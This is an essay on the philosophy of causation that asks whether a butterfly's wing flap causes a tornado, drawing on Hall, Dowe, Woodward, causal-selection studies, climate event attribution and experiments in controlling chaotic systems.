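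Suppose the flap is one of 20 small disturbances in an otherwise fixed atmosphere. Keeping some and removing the rest gives about a million possible combinations. If each combination leads to unrelated weather a month later, and the chance of a tornado in a certain county and hour is 1 in 18,000, about 58 combinations lead to one. There is almost certainly more than one minimally sufficient set, so we can't tell directly from the definition which disturbances produced the tornado.

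Hall can argue that the flap produces the tornado through a chain of short steps, since a producer of a producer also counts. But some of those steps may be more like Billy's shot. Because of the flap, a cloud that would have shaded a field might form somewhere else. The sun then heats the field, and a storm grows from the rising air. The storm depends on the cloud's absence, but an absent cloud doesn't push any air. Over a month, the route from flap to tornado would very probably include many steps like this.

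A defender of production could redescribe the missing cloud as a real patch of dry air with its own physical history. Hall allows for this. He thinks that whether one event produces another can depend on how much detail we use to describe them. If we describe the weather in terms of clouds and storms, the tornado depends on the flap but the flap does not produce it. The flap may count as one of a vast number of producers if we instead describe air pressing on air.

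Some philosophers doubt that there are two relations here. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, proposes that there is one kind of causal "stuff", which we talk about at two levels. Hall leaves open whether he has found two concepts of causation or two kinds, and compares the question to motherhood. One woman can supply the egg, another carry the child and a third raise it, and we can see the differences without settling how many meanings "mother" has.

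### Passing on momentum

Other philosophers have tried to define a connected physical process precisely. In 1984 Wesley Salmon proposed that a causal process is one that can carry a mark. A scratch on a moving car stays with the car, whereas a shadow normally can't keep a change made at one point along its path. But it was hard to define a mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* describes the Sydney Opera House's shadow, whose leading edge is at first closer to the Harbour Bridge and later closer to the Opera House. The shadow seems to have undergone a lasting change, yet it is not a causal process.

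Phil Dowe suggested using conserved quantities instead, such as energy, momentum and electric charge. Salmon adopted a version of this idea in *Causality Without Counterfactuals* (1994). The following year, Dowe wrote in *Causality and Conserved Quantities* that Salmon had replaced the capacity to transmit a mark with the transmission of an unchanging quantity. In Dowe's version, a *causal process* is the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity, and a *causal interaction* occurs when two such paths meet and the objects exchange some of that quantity.

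If producing a tornado requires only an unbroken chain of physical interactions leading to it, the flap easily qualifies. The wing gives momentum to the air, the air passes some of it to neighboring air, and a month is more than enough time for these exchanges to connect Brazil to Texas. But they also connect almost everything else to the tornado, including events that made no difference to it. Suppose someone sneezes in a field 10 km from the funnel a minute before it touches down. Sound travels about 20 km in that time, so an unbroken chain of collisions connects the sneeze to the tornado, even though the tornado would have touched down without it.

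The amount of energy a flap contributes to a tornado does not show whether the tornado depended on the flap. If the flap's energy spread evenly through the atmosphere, the roughly hundred thousand tonnes of air in a funnel would contain less than a trillionth of a joule of it, whether or not the tornado would have formed without the flap.

The encyclopedia describes a similar objection by the philosopher James Woodward. A player chalks the white ball, which then knocks the black ball into a pocket. Physical processes link the chalking to the black ball, but the chalking does not cause the ball to sink. Dowe answers by requiring that interactions also link the particular quantities involved. If someone gives a rolling steel ball an electric charge and the ball then hits another, the charge plays no part in the collision, because no interaction links it to the ball's momentum. This requirement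 excludes the charge, but not the sneeze or the flap, because momentum passes from one bit of air to the next the whole way.

Schaffer suggests adding dependence to the physical connection that Lewis's influence theory leaves out, which he calls *effluence*. On his proposal, one event causes another if a process leading to the second depends on the first. The sneeze fails this test because the storm that led to the tornado did not depend on it. The flap passes if the storm depended on it, and so does a door slammed the same afternoon, but the test at least reflects whether an event made a difference. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that none of the main accounts of causation is complete but that some can complement each other, as Schaffer's proposal illustrates.

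### A button, a speck of dust and a flap

Many causes supply very little energy. Pressing a button with a force of two newtons over three millimeters takes 0.006 joules, about as much as two flaps, yet the button can launch a missile. Engineers have arranged the fuel, wiring and guidance so that one particular thing happens when the circuit closes. The result is the same whether someone presses the button hard or gently, and whichever finger they use.

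Something similar happens naturally in supercooled water. Clean water can stay liquid well below 0°C because a very small ice crystal has so much surface for its volume that it melts before it can grow. A speck of dust gives the ice a surface to form on. Once a crystal is large enough to survive, freezing spreads through the water, and the heat it releases warms the rest. A liter of water at −10°C ends up at 0°C with about an eighth of it frozen. A different speck would produce a different pattern of crystals but the same amount of ice.

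*Does butterfly affect?* cast doubt on the butterfly as a cause by comparing it to a speck that makes supercooled water freeze. Outside a clean room, another speck would soon have started the freezing anyway. A LessWrong commenter objected that this is not a case of chaos. The water is in a *metastable* state, in which a small push sends it to a more stable one, and "stable states are exactly what chaos isn't". The commenter is right. The essay also compared the Europe of 1914 to supercooled water, in which almost anything could have set off the war. If so, the assassination of Franz Ferdinand was a trigger like the speck, rather than a small change amplified by chaos, like the wing flap.

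In a chaotic flow, by contrast, a slightly different flap gives a different result. In the doubling-map example, the flap brings a storm by turning three digits of the starting number from 011 into 111. A flap half as strong would turn them into 101, and one twice as strong would leave them at 011, so neither would bring a storm. The starting number is not ready for a storm in the way that a fueled missile is ready for launch.

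### Triggers are causes too

Someone might conclude that a real cause must either supply a fair share of the energy or release a prepared outcome. The energy requirement is hard to defend, because it would imply that pulling the trigger of many guns does not cause them to fire. In these guns, the finger's energy never reaches the bullet. Pulling the trigger moves a catch out of the way of a spring, and the spring drives the firing pin into the cartridge. The finger removes something that was preventing the gun from firing, so the case has the same structure as Billy's shot.

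Dowe counts double prevention as "quasi-causation", which he says plays much the same role as causation in explanations and decisions. According to the encyclopedia, Schaffer replied that if quasi-causation plays this role, it has the better claim to be called causation. This is convincing at least for guns, since a jury wouldn't acquit a gunman because of how the gun's catch worked.

Hall also counts dependence as a kind of causation, partly because of its role in decisions. Suppose you only want your team to win, and you know that it certainly will if you stay on the bench but probably won't if you play. You could help to produce a win only by playing, but you should stay on the bench. Hall also thinks that philosophers should ask about causation in an "egalitarian" sense, in which the oxygen in the air is as much a cause of a forest fire as the lightning. In that sense, a flap's weakness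 is no reason to exclude it from a tornado's causes.

The distinction between prepared and unprepared outcomes is more useful. It doesn't rule out the flap as a cause, but it helps us see what kind of cause the flap could be, which depends on when the flap happens. On the morning of a tornado, the warm, moist air and the wind shear may already be in place. In Markowski's simulations of such conditions, every inserted bubble of warm air grew into a storm with a tornado. Something that starts a storm in such air sets it off in the ordinary sense, as pressing a button launches a missile.

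A butterfly that flaps its wings a month before a storm can't release the storm's energy, because that energy is not there yet. Water vapor stays in the air for only about nine days on average, so most of the vapor that will feed the storm is still in the sea or the soil, and the sunlight that will evaporate it has not yet left the sun. The flap can only affect where the warm air, moisture and shear later come together.

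## How can one cause be named when every earlier detail mattered?

If the tornado would not have occurred without the flap, it would not have occurred without a great many other things either. A door slamming, a truck changing lanes and a dog shaking itself dry in Brazil that same afternoon would each have mattered as much as the butterfly to the tornado a month later. Lorenz made much the same point in 1972 about other butterflies and stronger creatures. This makes it hard to justify calling the flap "the cause", because the same could be said of any of these other events.

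A commenter on the LessWrong essay *against butterfly effect* complained that if everything is the cause of the tornado, being its cause "carries exactly 0 bits of information". Bits measure how far a statement narrows down the possibilities. If a fraction f of all earlier events are causes, learning that the flap is one of them gives log₂(1/f) bits. That is about 10 bits if one event in a thousand is a cause, and zero if all of them are.

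Not quite every earlier detail mattered. A sneeze in London just before the tornado formed made no difference to it, so calling the flap a cause at least distinguishes it from events that happened too late or too far away. But it doesn't distinguish the flap from anything else that disturbed the air a month earlier.

Some philosophers hold that fundamental physics has no place for causes, so neither the flap nor the dog is a cause. Others count all these events as causes and treat the choice of which to mention as a separate matter.

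### Doubts about causes in physics

In 1913 Bertrand Russell called the law of causality, the principle that the same cause always has the same effect, "a relic of a bygone age". Ross and Spurrett (2007), in *Notions of Cause*, explain that Russell thought rules of this kind were useful only in the infancy of a science. The rule "a stone thrown at a window breaks it" has exceptions, and to remove them we must add conditions about the glass, the wind and so on, until the conditions are so detailed that they will never occur twice. A mature science instead uses equations that relate the state of a system at one time to its state at another, and these work equally well forwards and backwards in time.

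The weather is an extreme case of what Russell described. A rule that predicted tornadoes a month ahead without exception would have to include nearly everything in the atmosphere.

Norton (2003), in *Causation as Folk Science*, presents believers in a universal principle of causality with a dilemma. If the principle rules anything out, some respectable theory turns out to violate it. If it rules nothing out, it is empty. One of Norton's examples comes from Newtonian mechanics. A point mass rests on top of a frictionless dome, whose shape makes the outward force grow as the square root of the distance r from the top. In suitable units,

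d²r/dt² = √r

In one solution, the mass stays at the top forever. In the others, it stays there until an arbitrary time T and then slides off, with r = (t − T)⁴/144. Nothing sets it moving, and the theory gives no probabilities for when it will start. The equation does not determine a unique future, and neither does the equation for two specks of dust in turbulent air.

Norton thinks we can still talk about causes. He compares them to caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century scientists believed heat to be. Heat behaves like a conserved fluid as long as none of it turns into work, so it is often convenient to treat it as one. Similarly, the world behaves as if it contained causes under favorable conditions. Norton gives the weather as an example where we would not look for one *dominant* cause, since the smallest causes in a chaotic system may have the largest effects.

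These arguments apply to ordinary causes as well as to the flap. If Russell was right, the match did not cause the fire either. Someone who accepts that matches cause fires needs a different reason to deny that a wing flap can cause a tornado.

### Rocks on desks and rocks on the moon

Elga (2005), in *Isolation and folk physics*, asks why everyday causal talk works as well as it does. To work out from the laws of physics what a rock on your desk will do in the next twentieth of a second, you would need to know the exact state of the entire Earth, because light can cross the planet in that time. Yet you can predict that the rock will sit there unless something pushes it.

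Elga argues that we can treat the rock as nearly isolated because the forces that reach it from far away are either tiny or almost constant. Tiny differences in force change the paths of the rock's molecules but are very unlikely to change what it visibly does. A diagram with an arrow from each thing that affects the rock's behavior would therefore have few arrows, while a diagram for something that responded to everything around it would have too many to be useful.

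Some objects are much more sensitive. A light detector may respond to a single photon, but almost nothing else affects it, so its diagram is still simple. Elga's hardest case is an imaginary device containing a speck of dust floating in a sealed glass container. Every ten minutes, the device whistles if the speck last jiggled to the left and beeps if it last moved to the right. If someone moved a one-pound rock on the moon by a foot, the pattern of sounds would soon be different.

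We can still describe this device simply, as a coin toss. Nobody could find a practical rule for betting on the beeps that did better than 50%, and moving rocks on the moon doesn't change that. So we can again treat the device as isolated, as long as we ask only about the probability of a beep.

A tornado a month ahead is similar. We can give a certain county about a 1 in 18,000 chance of a tornado in a certain hour, and leave out the butterfly, the dog and the door. Weather a day ahead is more like the casino roulette wheels of the 1970s, which Elga also discusses. Most people could only treat the wheels as random, but gamblers who measured the speeds of the ball and the wheel could partly predict where the ball would land.

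This explains why it's sensible to leave butterflies out of an account of the weather, but it doesn't show that they make no difference. Moving the moon rock still changed the pattern of sounds. Loew, in *Causation, physics, and fit*, points out that everyday explanations leave out a lot too. A stone on its way to a window would miss if billions of air molecules all happened to hit it from the same side. We can ignore the molecules because this practically never happens. But changing almost any of the details we leave out of a forecast for next month would change the weather, and we leave them out because we can't use them.

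### Pens, lightning and butterflies

Bebb and Beebee note in *Causal selection and egalitarianism* that much of the philosophical literature uses "cause" in the egalitarian sense that Hall recommends. John Stuart Mill thought the real cause was all the conditions together. Lewis said he had nothing to say about the "invidious discrimination" by which we call one condition the cause and the others mere background.

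But people do single out some causes over others, and in regular ways. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) describe an experiment that used a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether each person caused the problem, people gave an average rating of 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant, although the problem depended equally on both.

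Hitchcock and Knobe think we notice abnormal events, those that are rare or break a rule, and imagine something more normal in their place. If that would have changed the outcome, we call the abnormal event the cause. They argue this habit is useful because it directs us to things worth changing. A student who fails a test might have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher, but it is more useful for her to think about how much she drank the night before.

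A measure that Thomas Icard and colleagues proposed in 2017 makes the role of rarity more precise. As Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, describes it, the score of a cause C is

(1 − P(C)) × N + P(C) × S

N is the chance that the effect would not have occurred without C, in the situation as it was. S is the chance that C would bring about the effect in general. Suppose a fire needs both lightning (probability 0.01) and dry leaves (probability 0.5). N is 1 for both. S is 0.5 for the lightning, since it starts a fire only if the leaves are dry, and 0.01 for the leaves. The lightning scores 0.995 and the leaves about 0.505, which fits our habit of blaming the lightning. When either of two events would have been enough by itself, people prefer the more *normal* one as the cause, and the measure matches that preference too.

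For a flap a month before a tornado, N is close to 1 and S is close to 0, so the score is about 1 − P(flap). Butterflies in flight flap constantly, so P(flap) is high and the score is low. A weather balloon bursting in the same place, which happens perhaps one day in a thousand, would score about 0.999. The tornado may have depended equally on both, but we would find the balloon more worth mentioning. The sneeze in London would score almost nothing, because its N is zero.

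The cause we name also depends on what we compare the outcome with. If you ask why a thunderstorm produced a tornado and not just rain, a good answer is the wind shear. If you ask why the storm came on Tuesday and not Monday, the answer may be that the moist air arrived overnight. The flap is an answer only to the very odd question of why this month's weather differs from the weather in a world that was identical until its butterfly sat still. The choice also depends on our purpose, since a forecaster wants something measurable and a builder wants to know why the roof came off.

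Bebb and Beebee worry that if such interests are part of our concept of causation, what causes what will depend on us. In their example, plants die because nobody watered them, and people blame the gardener and not the Queen, although the plants would have lived if either had watered them. Woodward replies that our interests determine which of several causal questions we ask, but not the answer. On this view, deciding that the flap isn't worth singling out gives no evidence about whether the tornado depended on it.

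### The assassination of Franz Ferdinand

*against butterfly effect* gives a good reason to distinguish the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 from a butterfly's wing flap, though people sometimes treat both as small events with enormous consequences. Franz Ferdinand was heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and his life was connected in predictable ways with the lives of millions of people. Nobody watching a butterfly could say that it had made a tornado more likely, but a well-informed observer on the day of the shooting could have said that the assassination made war with Serbia more likely, that alliances might draw in other countries, and that New Zealand would probably follow Britain.

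In another respect, the butterfly may have a stronger claim to be a cause than the assassination. If Europe was like supercooled water, the assassination pushed it strongly towards war, but another crisis would soon have started the war anyway. The tornado very probably would not have occurred without the flap, even though the flap did not push the weather towards a tornado.

Even the accidents of that day differ from the flap. The archduke's driver took a wrong turn and stopped close to Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke. Wrong turns don't generally make war more likely, but anyone who knew that an armed assassin was standing on that corner could have seen the danger of this one. A bystander in Brazil could learn nothing about the butterfly that would reveal a similar danger.

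### How climate scientists assign causes

Climate scientists regularly have to name causes in chaotic weather. A heat wave depends on countless details of the earlier atmosphere, and some scientists have argued that because every weather event has many causes, nobody can say that carbon dioxide emissions caused any particular one. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, reply that this objection requires a cause to be both necessary and sufficient for its effect, a standard hardly anything would meet.

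The usual method starts with a *forcing*, an outside influence on the climate such as greenhouse gas emissions. Researchers run a climate model many times with the forcing and many times without it, and count how often a certain kind of event occurs. Unlike in a twin experiment, the weather varies freely from run to run, so the effects of chaos average out. The event's probability is p₁ with the forcing and p₀ without it.

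Hannart and colleagues use these to calculate two quantities that Judea Pearl had defined. The *probability of necessity*, PN, is the probability that the event would not have occurred without the factor, given that both did occur. The *probability of sufficiency*, PS, is the probability that the event would have occurred with the factor, given that neither did. Under two assumptions,

PN = 1 − p₀/p₁

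PS = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)

The two assumptions are that nothing distorts the comparison by affecting both the factor and the event, and that the factor never prevents the event.

Suppose that emissions raise the yearly chance of a certain heat wave from 0.01 to 0.04 and never prevent one. Then the probability of necessity (PN) is 1 − 0.01/0.04, or 0.75, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 1 − 0.96/0.99, or about 0.03. Imagine 10,000 years, each with and without emissions. There are 400 heat waves with emissions and 100 without. All 100 are among the 400, so the other 300 needed the emissions, and 300/400 is 0.75. Emissions would also cause a heat wave in 300 of the 9,900 years that would not otherwise have one, which is about 3%.

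Whether a cause's necessity or sufficiency matters depends on what we want to know. Hannart and colleagues imagine someone who fires a gun in an apparently deserted place and hits a person a kilometer away. The shot was almost certainly necessary for the injury, but far from sufficient, since a light gust could have carried the bullet off course. A court would care about necessity, while someone planning for future heat waves would also want to know how reliably emissions cause them.

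How we define the event matters just as much. For the European heat wave of 2003, Hannart and colleagues chose illustrative figures from wide ranges of estimates: a summer that hot once in 125 years with human influence and once in 1,250 years without it. These figures give a probability of 0.9 that human influence was necessary (PN) and 0.0072 that it was sufficient (PS). If the event is instead at least one such summer in 200 years, and the yearly chances stay constant, both probabilities are about 0.8. So emissions were very probably necessary for a heat wave in 2003 but far from sufficient, whereas they were probably both necessary and sufficient for a heat wave at some time in the industrial period.

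Later papers have extended the method. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) applies it to long-term climate changes as well as single events. *Climate extreme event attribution using multivariate peaks-over-thresholds modeling and counterfactual theory* (2019) applies it to extremes that involve several variables or places at once. It also warns against reading too much into a low probability that a factor is both necessary and sufficient. In our example, that probability is p₁ − p₀, only 0.03, even though emissions quadrupled the risk. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) reports an "attribution ratio" alongside PN and PS to cover human influences that make an extreme event less likely as well as those that make it more likely.

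### Why the formula gives the flap a zero

For a flap a month before the tornado, mixing makes p₀ and p₁ practically equal. The formula then gives a PN of 1 − 1 = 0, which seems to mean that the tornado would certainly have occurred without the flap.

But the formula assumes that the factor never prevents the event, and a flap can prevent a storm. In the doubling-map example, the chance of a storm was 1/8 with or without the flap, so the formula gives a PN of zero. Yet whenever a storm followed the flap, there would have been no storm without it, so the true PN was 1.

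Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much the two probabilities can tell us if we drop this assumption. As long as nothing distorts the comparison, PN lies between

max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ and min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁

These limits can't be narrowed without further assumptions. If p₀ and p₁ are equal and no greater than 1/2, the limits are 0 and 1, so even perfect statistics on flaps and tornadoes would not rule out any value of PN. PN is 0 for John's sneeze and 1 for the flap in the doubling map.

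To narrow the range, we need to know something about how the weather works. If the weather is mixing, keeping the butterfly still amounts to drawing new weather at random, so the chance of no tornado is about 1 − p₀, where p₀ is the usual chance of such a tornado. PN is therefore about 0.99994 for a tornado in a particular county in a particular hour, but only about 0.71 for one somewhere in Texas on a particular day.

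Hannart and colleagues assume that a forcing doesn't prevent an event it generally makes more likely, because they consider that physically unrealistic for many kinds of events. For the 2003 heat wave, this is plausible if we imagine the same summer with a degree or so of extra warmth. But a century of emissions disturbs the air far more than a butterfly does, so without those emissions Europe would have had different weather that year. Some years that were mild would have been hot, which means the emissions prevented heat in those years. Hannart and colleagues note that without their assumption, 1 − p₀/p₁ is only a lower limit for PN.

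The table compares emissions with a wing flap, on the assumption that the weather with each factor is unrelated to the weather without it. For the flap, the event is a tornado that has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring.

| In 10,000 comparisons | Emissions and heat waves | Flap and tornadoes |
|---|---|---|
| Events with the factor | 400 | 100 |
| Events without the factor | 100 | 100 |
| Events that occur either way | 4 | 1 |
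| Events the factor brings about | 396 | 99 |
| Events the factor prevents | 96 | 99 |

PN is 0.99 for both the emissions (396/400) and the flap (99/100). The emissions figure would be lower if something that emissions don't affect, such as a volcanic eruption, tended to cool the same summers in both worlds. It could fall as low as 0.75 if every heat wave that occurred without emissions also occurred with them.

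Taken literally, the probability of necessity (PN) gives climate scientists little reason to name emissions rather than butterflies. Courts have often required a factor to at least double the risk before holding someone responsible, and Tian and Pearl show that doubling the risk guarantees a PN of at least 1/2. But a flap also has a PN above 1/2 for any sufficiently rare event, even though it doesn't change the risk. Emissions differ from the flap because they cause 300 more heat waves than they prevent, while the flap causes exactly as many tornadoes as it prevents. The formula 1 − p₀/p₁ reflects this surplus, giving 0.75 for the emissions and zero for the flap. It is therefore a poor measure of whether one tornado depended on one flap, but a good guide to which causes are worth naming.

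## Is a dependence that nobody can use for control still causation?

We can expect fewer heat waves if we cut emissions, but not fewer tornadoes if we keep butterflies still. Some philosophers think this practical difference is part of what we mean by causation. According to *interventionism*, a causal claim is about what would change if we changed something else, and we have the idea of a cause mainly because we need to know this to act.

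### Silencing the rooster

An *intervention* is a change to one variable, made from outside, that affects others only through that variable. If we silence a rooster that crows before sunrise, the sun still rises, so the crowing doesn't cause the sunrise, even though it helps us predict it. Interventions don't have to be humanly possible. The Moon causes the tides because the tides would change if something moved the Moon, even though nobody can.

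James Woodward developed the best-known version of this view. Park quotes his 2021 definition, in which X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would bring "a regular change in the value of Y". The word "regular" rules out the flap as a cause, because making butterflies flap or keeping them still would not make tornadoes more or less common.

*Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships* (Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo, 2018) summarizes a weaker formulation of Woodward's framework, in which X is causally relevant to Y if intervening on X would change Y in at least one background circumstance. The flap very probably meets this standard, because there would very probably have been no tornado if the butterfly had been kept still in the actual atmosphere. Interventionists therefore have to specify how regular the change must be to decide whether the flap is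 a cause.

### A letter, a gunshot and a meteor

In *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, Woodward (2006) calls a causal claim *sensitive* if it is true in the actual circumstances but would be false if they were slightly different. The less sensitive a claim is, the greater its *stability*.

Woodward takes one of his examples from David Lewis, who imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation. The letter gets someone a job, the person who would otherwise have had that job goes elsewhere, and before long several people have met and married different partners. Their descendants, who would not have existed without the letter, eventually die, so their deaths depend on the letter. Woodward reports that every audience laughed at the claim that the letter caused these deaths. Nobody laughs at the claim that shooting someone through the heart at close range caused a death, because such a shot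 would be fatal in almost any circumstances.

The claim that one event caused another involves two conditionals. The first is that if the cause occurs, the effect occurs, and the second is that if the cause doesn't occur, the effect doesn't either. Woodward argues that the stability of the first matters more to us. For example, he would not have written his essay if a large meteor had hit him, but it sounds odd to say that he wrote it *because* no meteor hit him. Even with no meteor, he might easily not have written it, perhaps because nobody had invited him to give the talks that prompted it. If a meteor had killed him, we would readily say that it caused him not to write the essay, since a meteor strike would have that result in almost any circumstances.

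The flap and the tornado fit the same pattern. If the ordinary chance of a tornado in a particular county and hour is 1 in 18,000, then "if the butterfly hadn't flapped, there would have been no tornado" is very stable, because it would hold in about 17,999 of 18,000 slightly different atmospheres. "If the butterfly flaps, there will be a tornado" would hold in only one of them.

A small change can also reverse the flap's effect. In the doubling-map example, changing a single digit of the starting number can turn a flap that brings a storm into one that prevents a storm or makes no difference.

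The flap is also an odder cause than the letter or the missing meteor, because it did not make the tornado more likely. Lewis's letter made it more likely that those particular descendants would exist, and the absence of a meteor made the essay more likely.

We can sometimes make a sensitive relation easier to accept by dividing it into stable steps. It's puzzling to hear that Suzy broke a bottle by scratching her nose, until we learn that Billy had promised to throw a rock at the bottle if she did. Each step is stable, because people usually keep their promises and rocks usually break bottles. We can't divide the path from the flap to the tornado in this way, because its steps are reliable only when described in more detail than anyone could observe.

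Woodward also uses sensitivity to explain people's unease about Hall's example of the pilots, in which Billy shoots down a fighter that would have stopped Suzy's bombing. Hall attributed the unease to the lack of a physical process connecting the shot to the bombing. But in the bacterium *E. coli*, a protein blocks the genes for the enzymes that digest lactose, and lactose disables the protein. This is also double prevention, yet geneticists readily say that lactose controls the enzymes. The bacterium's mechanism works in a wide range of conditions, whereas the bombing might not have followed Billy's shot if Suzy had changed her mind or met a second fighter. If Woodward is right, people may hesitate to call the flap a cause more because its effect is unstable than because the physical connection is weak.

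Stable relations are useful because we rarely know all the circumstances in which we act. Woodward imagines a murderer choosing between a robust poison, which kills almost anyone, and a fragile one, which kills only under special conditions. A murderer who doesn't know whether those conditions hold should choose the robust poison, even if the fragile one is deadlier when they do. The flap is even less useful than the fragile poison, because it is like a drug that saves as many people as it kills, with no way to tell in advance who will be saved.

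However, Woodward does not deny that sensitive relations are causal. He takes no position on whether Lewis's letter literally caused the deaths. He suggests that philosophers spend less time deciding what counts as a cause and more time studying how unusual cases differ from ordinary ones.

### Sore antennas

Vasilyeva and colleagues tested whether people judge unstable relations to be weaker causes. They asked 182 people to imagine being scientists on a fictional planet. In one story, the scientist studies lizard-like animals called zelmos and finds that eating yona plants raises their risk of sore antennas by about 40 percentage points. In a second experiment, half of the zelmos drink salty water and half drink fresh water.

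In the stable version of the story, yonas raise the risk by about the same amount in zelmos that drink salty water and in those that don't. In the unstable version, they raise it by more than 80 points in the zelmos that drink salty water and by almost nothing in the others. The average increase is about the same in both versions. Each participant read four stories with this structure, two stable and two unstable, and rated how much they agreed with a causal or explanatory claim on a scale from 1 to 7.

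Participants agreed significantly less with the claims in the unstable stories, both general claims, such as that yonas cause sore antennas in zelmos, and claims about one animal, such as that yonas gave a zelmo named Timmy sore antennas. They did not know which kind of water Timmy had drunk.

The result for Timmy is more surprising. If yonas never prevent soreness, the overall figures determine the chance that Timmy would have been fine without them, and those figures were about the same in both versions. So people cared whether yonas would have had the same effect on other zelmos, not just how likely it was that the yonas had made a difference to Timmy.

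In a second study, with 393 people, the researchers varied how common the necessary condition was, making the unstable relation hold for 30%, 50% or 70% of the animals. People rated unstable relations lower in all three cases, and the percentage made no reliable difference. A third study described a vitamin that strengthened bones either in everyone or only in people with a certain gene. The researchers took the results as evidence that people may see stable relations as better guides to action, even when the expected benefit is the same.

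These studies support Woodward's account of how people judge causes, but none of them included a case as extreme as the butterfly. Even in the unstable stories, yonas raised the risk on average, and their effect depended on a single condition that the scientist could identify. Lower agreement with the causal claims also doesn't mean that participants rejected them. We can't tell from these studies how people would rate a cause whose average effect is zero.

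### Holding a chaotic system in place

Park argues that nobody could use a flap to raise or lower the chance of a distant tornado. Even someone with "god-like" control over the air would need equally god-like prediction to know which movements to choose. But researchers have steered some chaotic systems with much less control and prediction than that.

The mathematician John von Neumann hoped that small pushes in the right places could turn any unstable motion into a stable one. *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, by Dubé and Després, includes the judgment that he was wrong, because a small disturbance to a chaotic motion just leads to another chaotic motion. The paper then describes methods of controlling chaos that avoid this problem.

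Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke proposed one such method in 1990. A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many repeating paths. They are all unstable, so the system never stays on one for long, but it eventually passes close to any of them. The controller waits until the system is close to a chosen path, then keeps it there with small, repeated corrections.

The doubling map shows why the corrections can stay small. If we start at exactly 1/3, the number alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, but any error doubles at every step. Suppose we can measure the number to within a millionth and correct it after every step. Each correction leaves an error of at most a millionth, which doubles to two millionths before we measure again. The new measurement can be off by another millionth, so we never need to move the number by more than about three millionths. If we corrected it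 only every ten steps, we would have to move it by up to about a thousandth. If we stopped correcting it, the error would grow as large as the whole range in about 20 steps.

William Ditto, Steven Rauseo and Mark Spano used the method in a laboratory later in 1990. They made a chaotically bending metal ribbon move in a regular rhythm by slightly adjusting the magnetic field around it.

### Aiming for a storm

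Small pushes can also quickly bring a chaotic system to a chosen state, which physicists call *targeting*. Troy Shinbrot and colleagues, including Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, demonstrated this with a similar ribbon in 1992. NASA engineers had used the same kind of sensitivity in the early 1980s to redirect a spacecraft from near the Earth and the Moon to a comet with very little fuel.

We can aim for a storm in the doubling map too. A storm occurs at the 30th step if binary digits 31 to 33 of the starting number are all 1. Someone who knows those three digits can always change them to 111 by adding less than a billionth to the starting number. Without that knowledge, the chance of a storm will still be 1/8 whatever amount they choose to add.

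Someone who can see fewer digits has to wait until digits 31 to 33 have moved far enough left to be visible, and by then the push must be larger.

| Number of digits the controller can see | First step at which they can choose the right push | Largest push they might need |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | At the start | Less than a billionth |
| 23 | Step 10 | Less than a millionth |
| 13 | Step 20 | Less than a thousandth |
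| 3 | Step 30 | 7/8 |

Each extra digit of knowledge about the state lets the controller act one step earlier, with a push half as large. Chaos therefore helps a controller who knows the state well, because it amplifies the push.

### Keeping Lorenz's model in one wing

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried to stop the fluid in Lorenz's three equations from reversing direction, which means keeping the trajectory in one wing of the butterfly-shaped attractor. They ran the model once to represent nature and gave a separate controller only inaccurate measurements of that run, one set every eight time steps. The controller combined these with three forecasts, each covering about four circuits of the wing.

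If any forecast showed a reversal, the controller applied a small push at each of the next seven steps. It calculated the pushes from the difference between a forecast with a reversal and one without. Then it took new measurements and started again.

With pushes of size 0.05 in the model's units, the fluid kept turning in the same direction for more than 100 circuits in 39 of 40 trials. These pushes were about a sixth the size of the controller's typical error in estimating the state. Random pushes were ineffective. Pushes of 0.02 were usually too weak, succeeding in 2 of the 40 trials, and pushes of 0.5 succeeded in 21. The method also rarely worked when the forecasts covered less than two and a half circuits.

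The controller worked without perfect knowledge of the state. It could predict only about four circuits ahead, but it controlled the system for more than 100 by repeatedly measuring and correcting. Park is right that choosing a single push at the start that would work for that long would require extraordinary knowledge, but a series of pushes, each based on a short forecast, requires much less.

Later researchers extended these results. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) describes a method that controls the same model with smaller pushes, and finds that longer forecasts give the system more time to amplify an early push. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) used small pushes to avoid extreme events in a larger model, even though the controller could observe only part of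 it.

Random disturbances do not necessarily make control impossible either. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) describes a way to keep the fluid in Lorenz's equations moving chaotically at a setting where it would otherwise settle into steady rotation. Controls no larger than 0.055 were enough, even though the random disturbances could be as large as 0.080.

### Weakening a simulated cyclone

Attempts to control real storms began long before this work. In September 1961, an aircraft dropped silver iodide into Hurricane Esther, and a second aircraft then measured weaker winds near the storm's eye. The American project that followed, Stormfury, ran until the 1980s without establishing that seeding weakens hurricanes. A Japanese research program now aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026).

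Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, applied a method like Miyoshi and Sun's to a simulated tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, the controller compared 100 one-hour forecasts with a target for the storm's central pressure. It then removed water vapor near the sea surface where, according to the forecasts, this would weaken the storm most, typically about 250 km from the center. The storm weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment, all but the one that restricted the interventions to the smallest areas.

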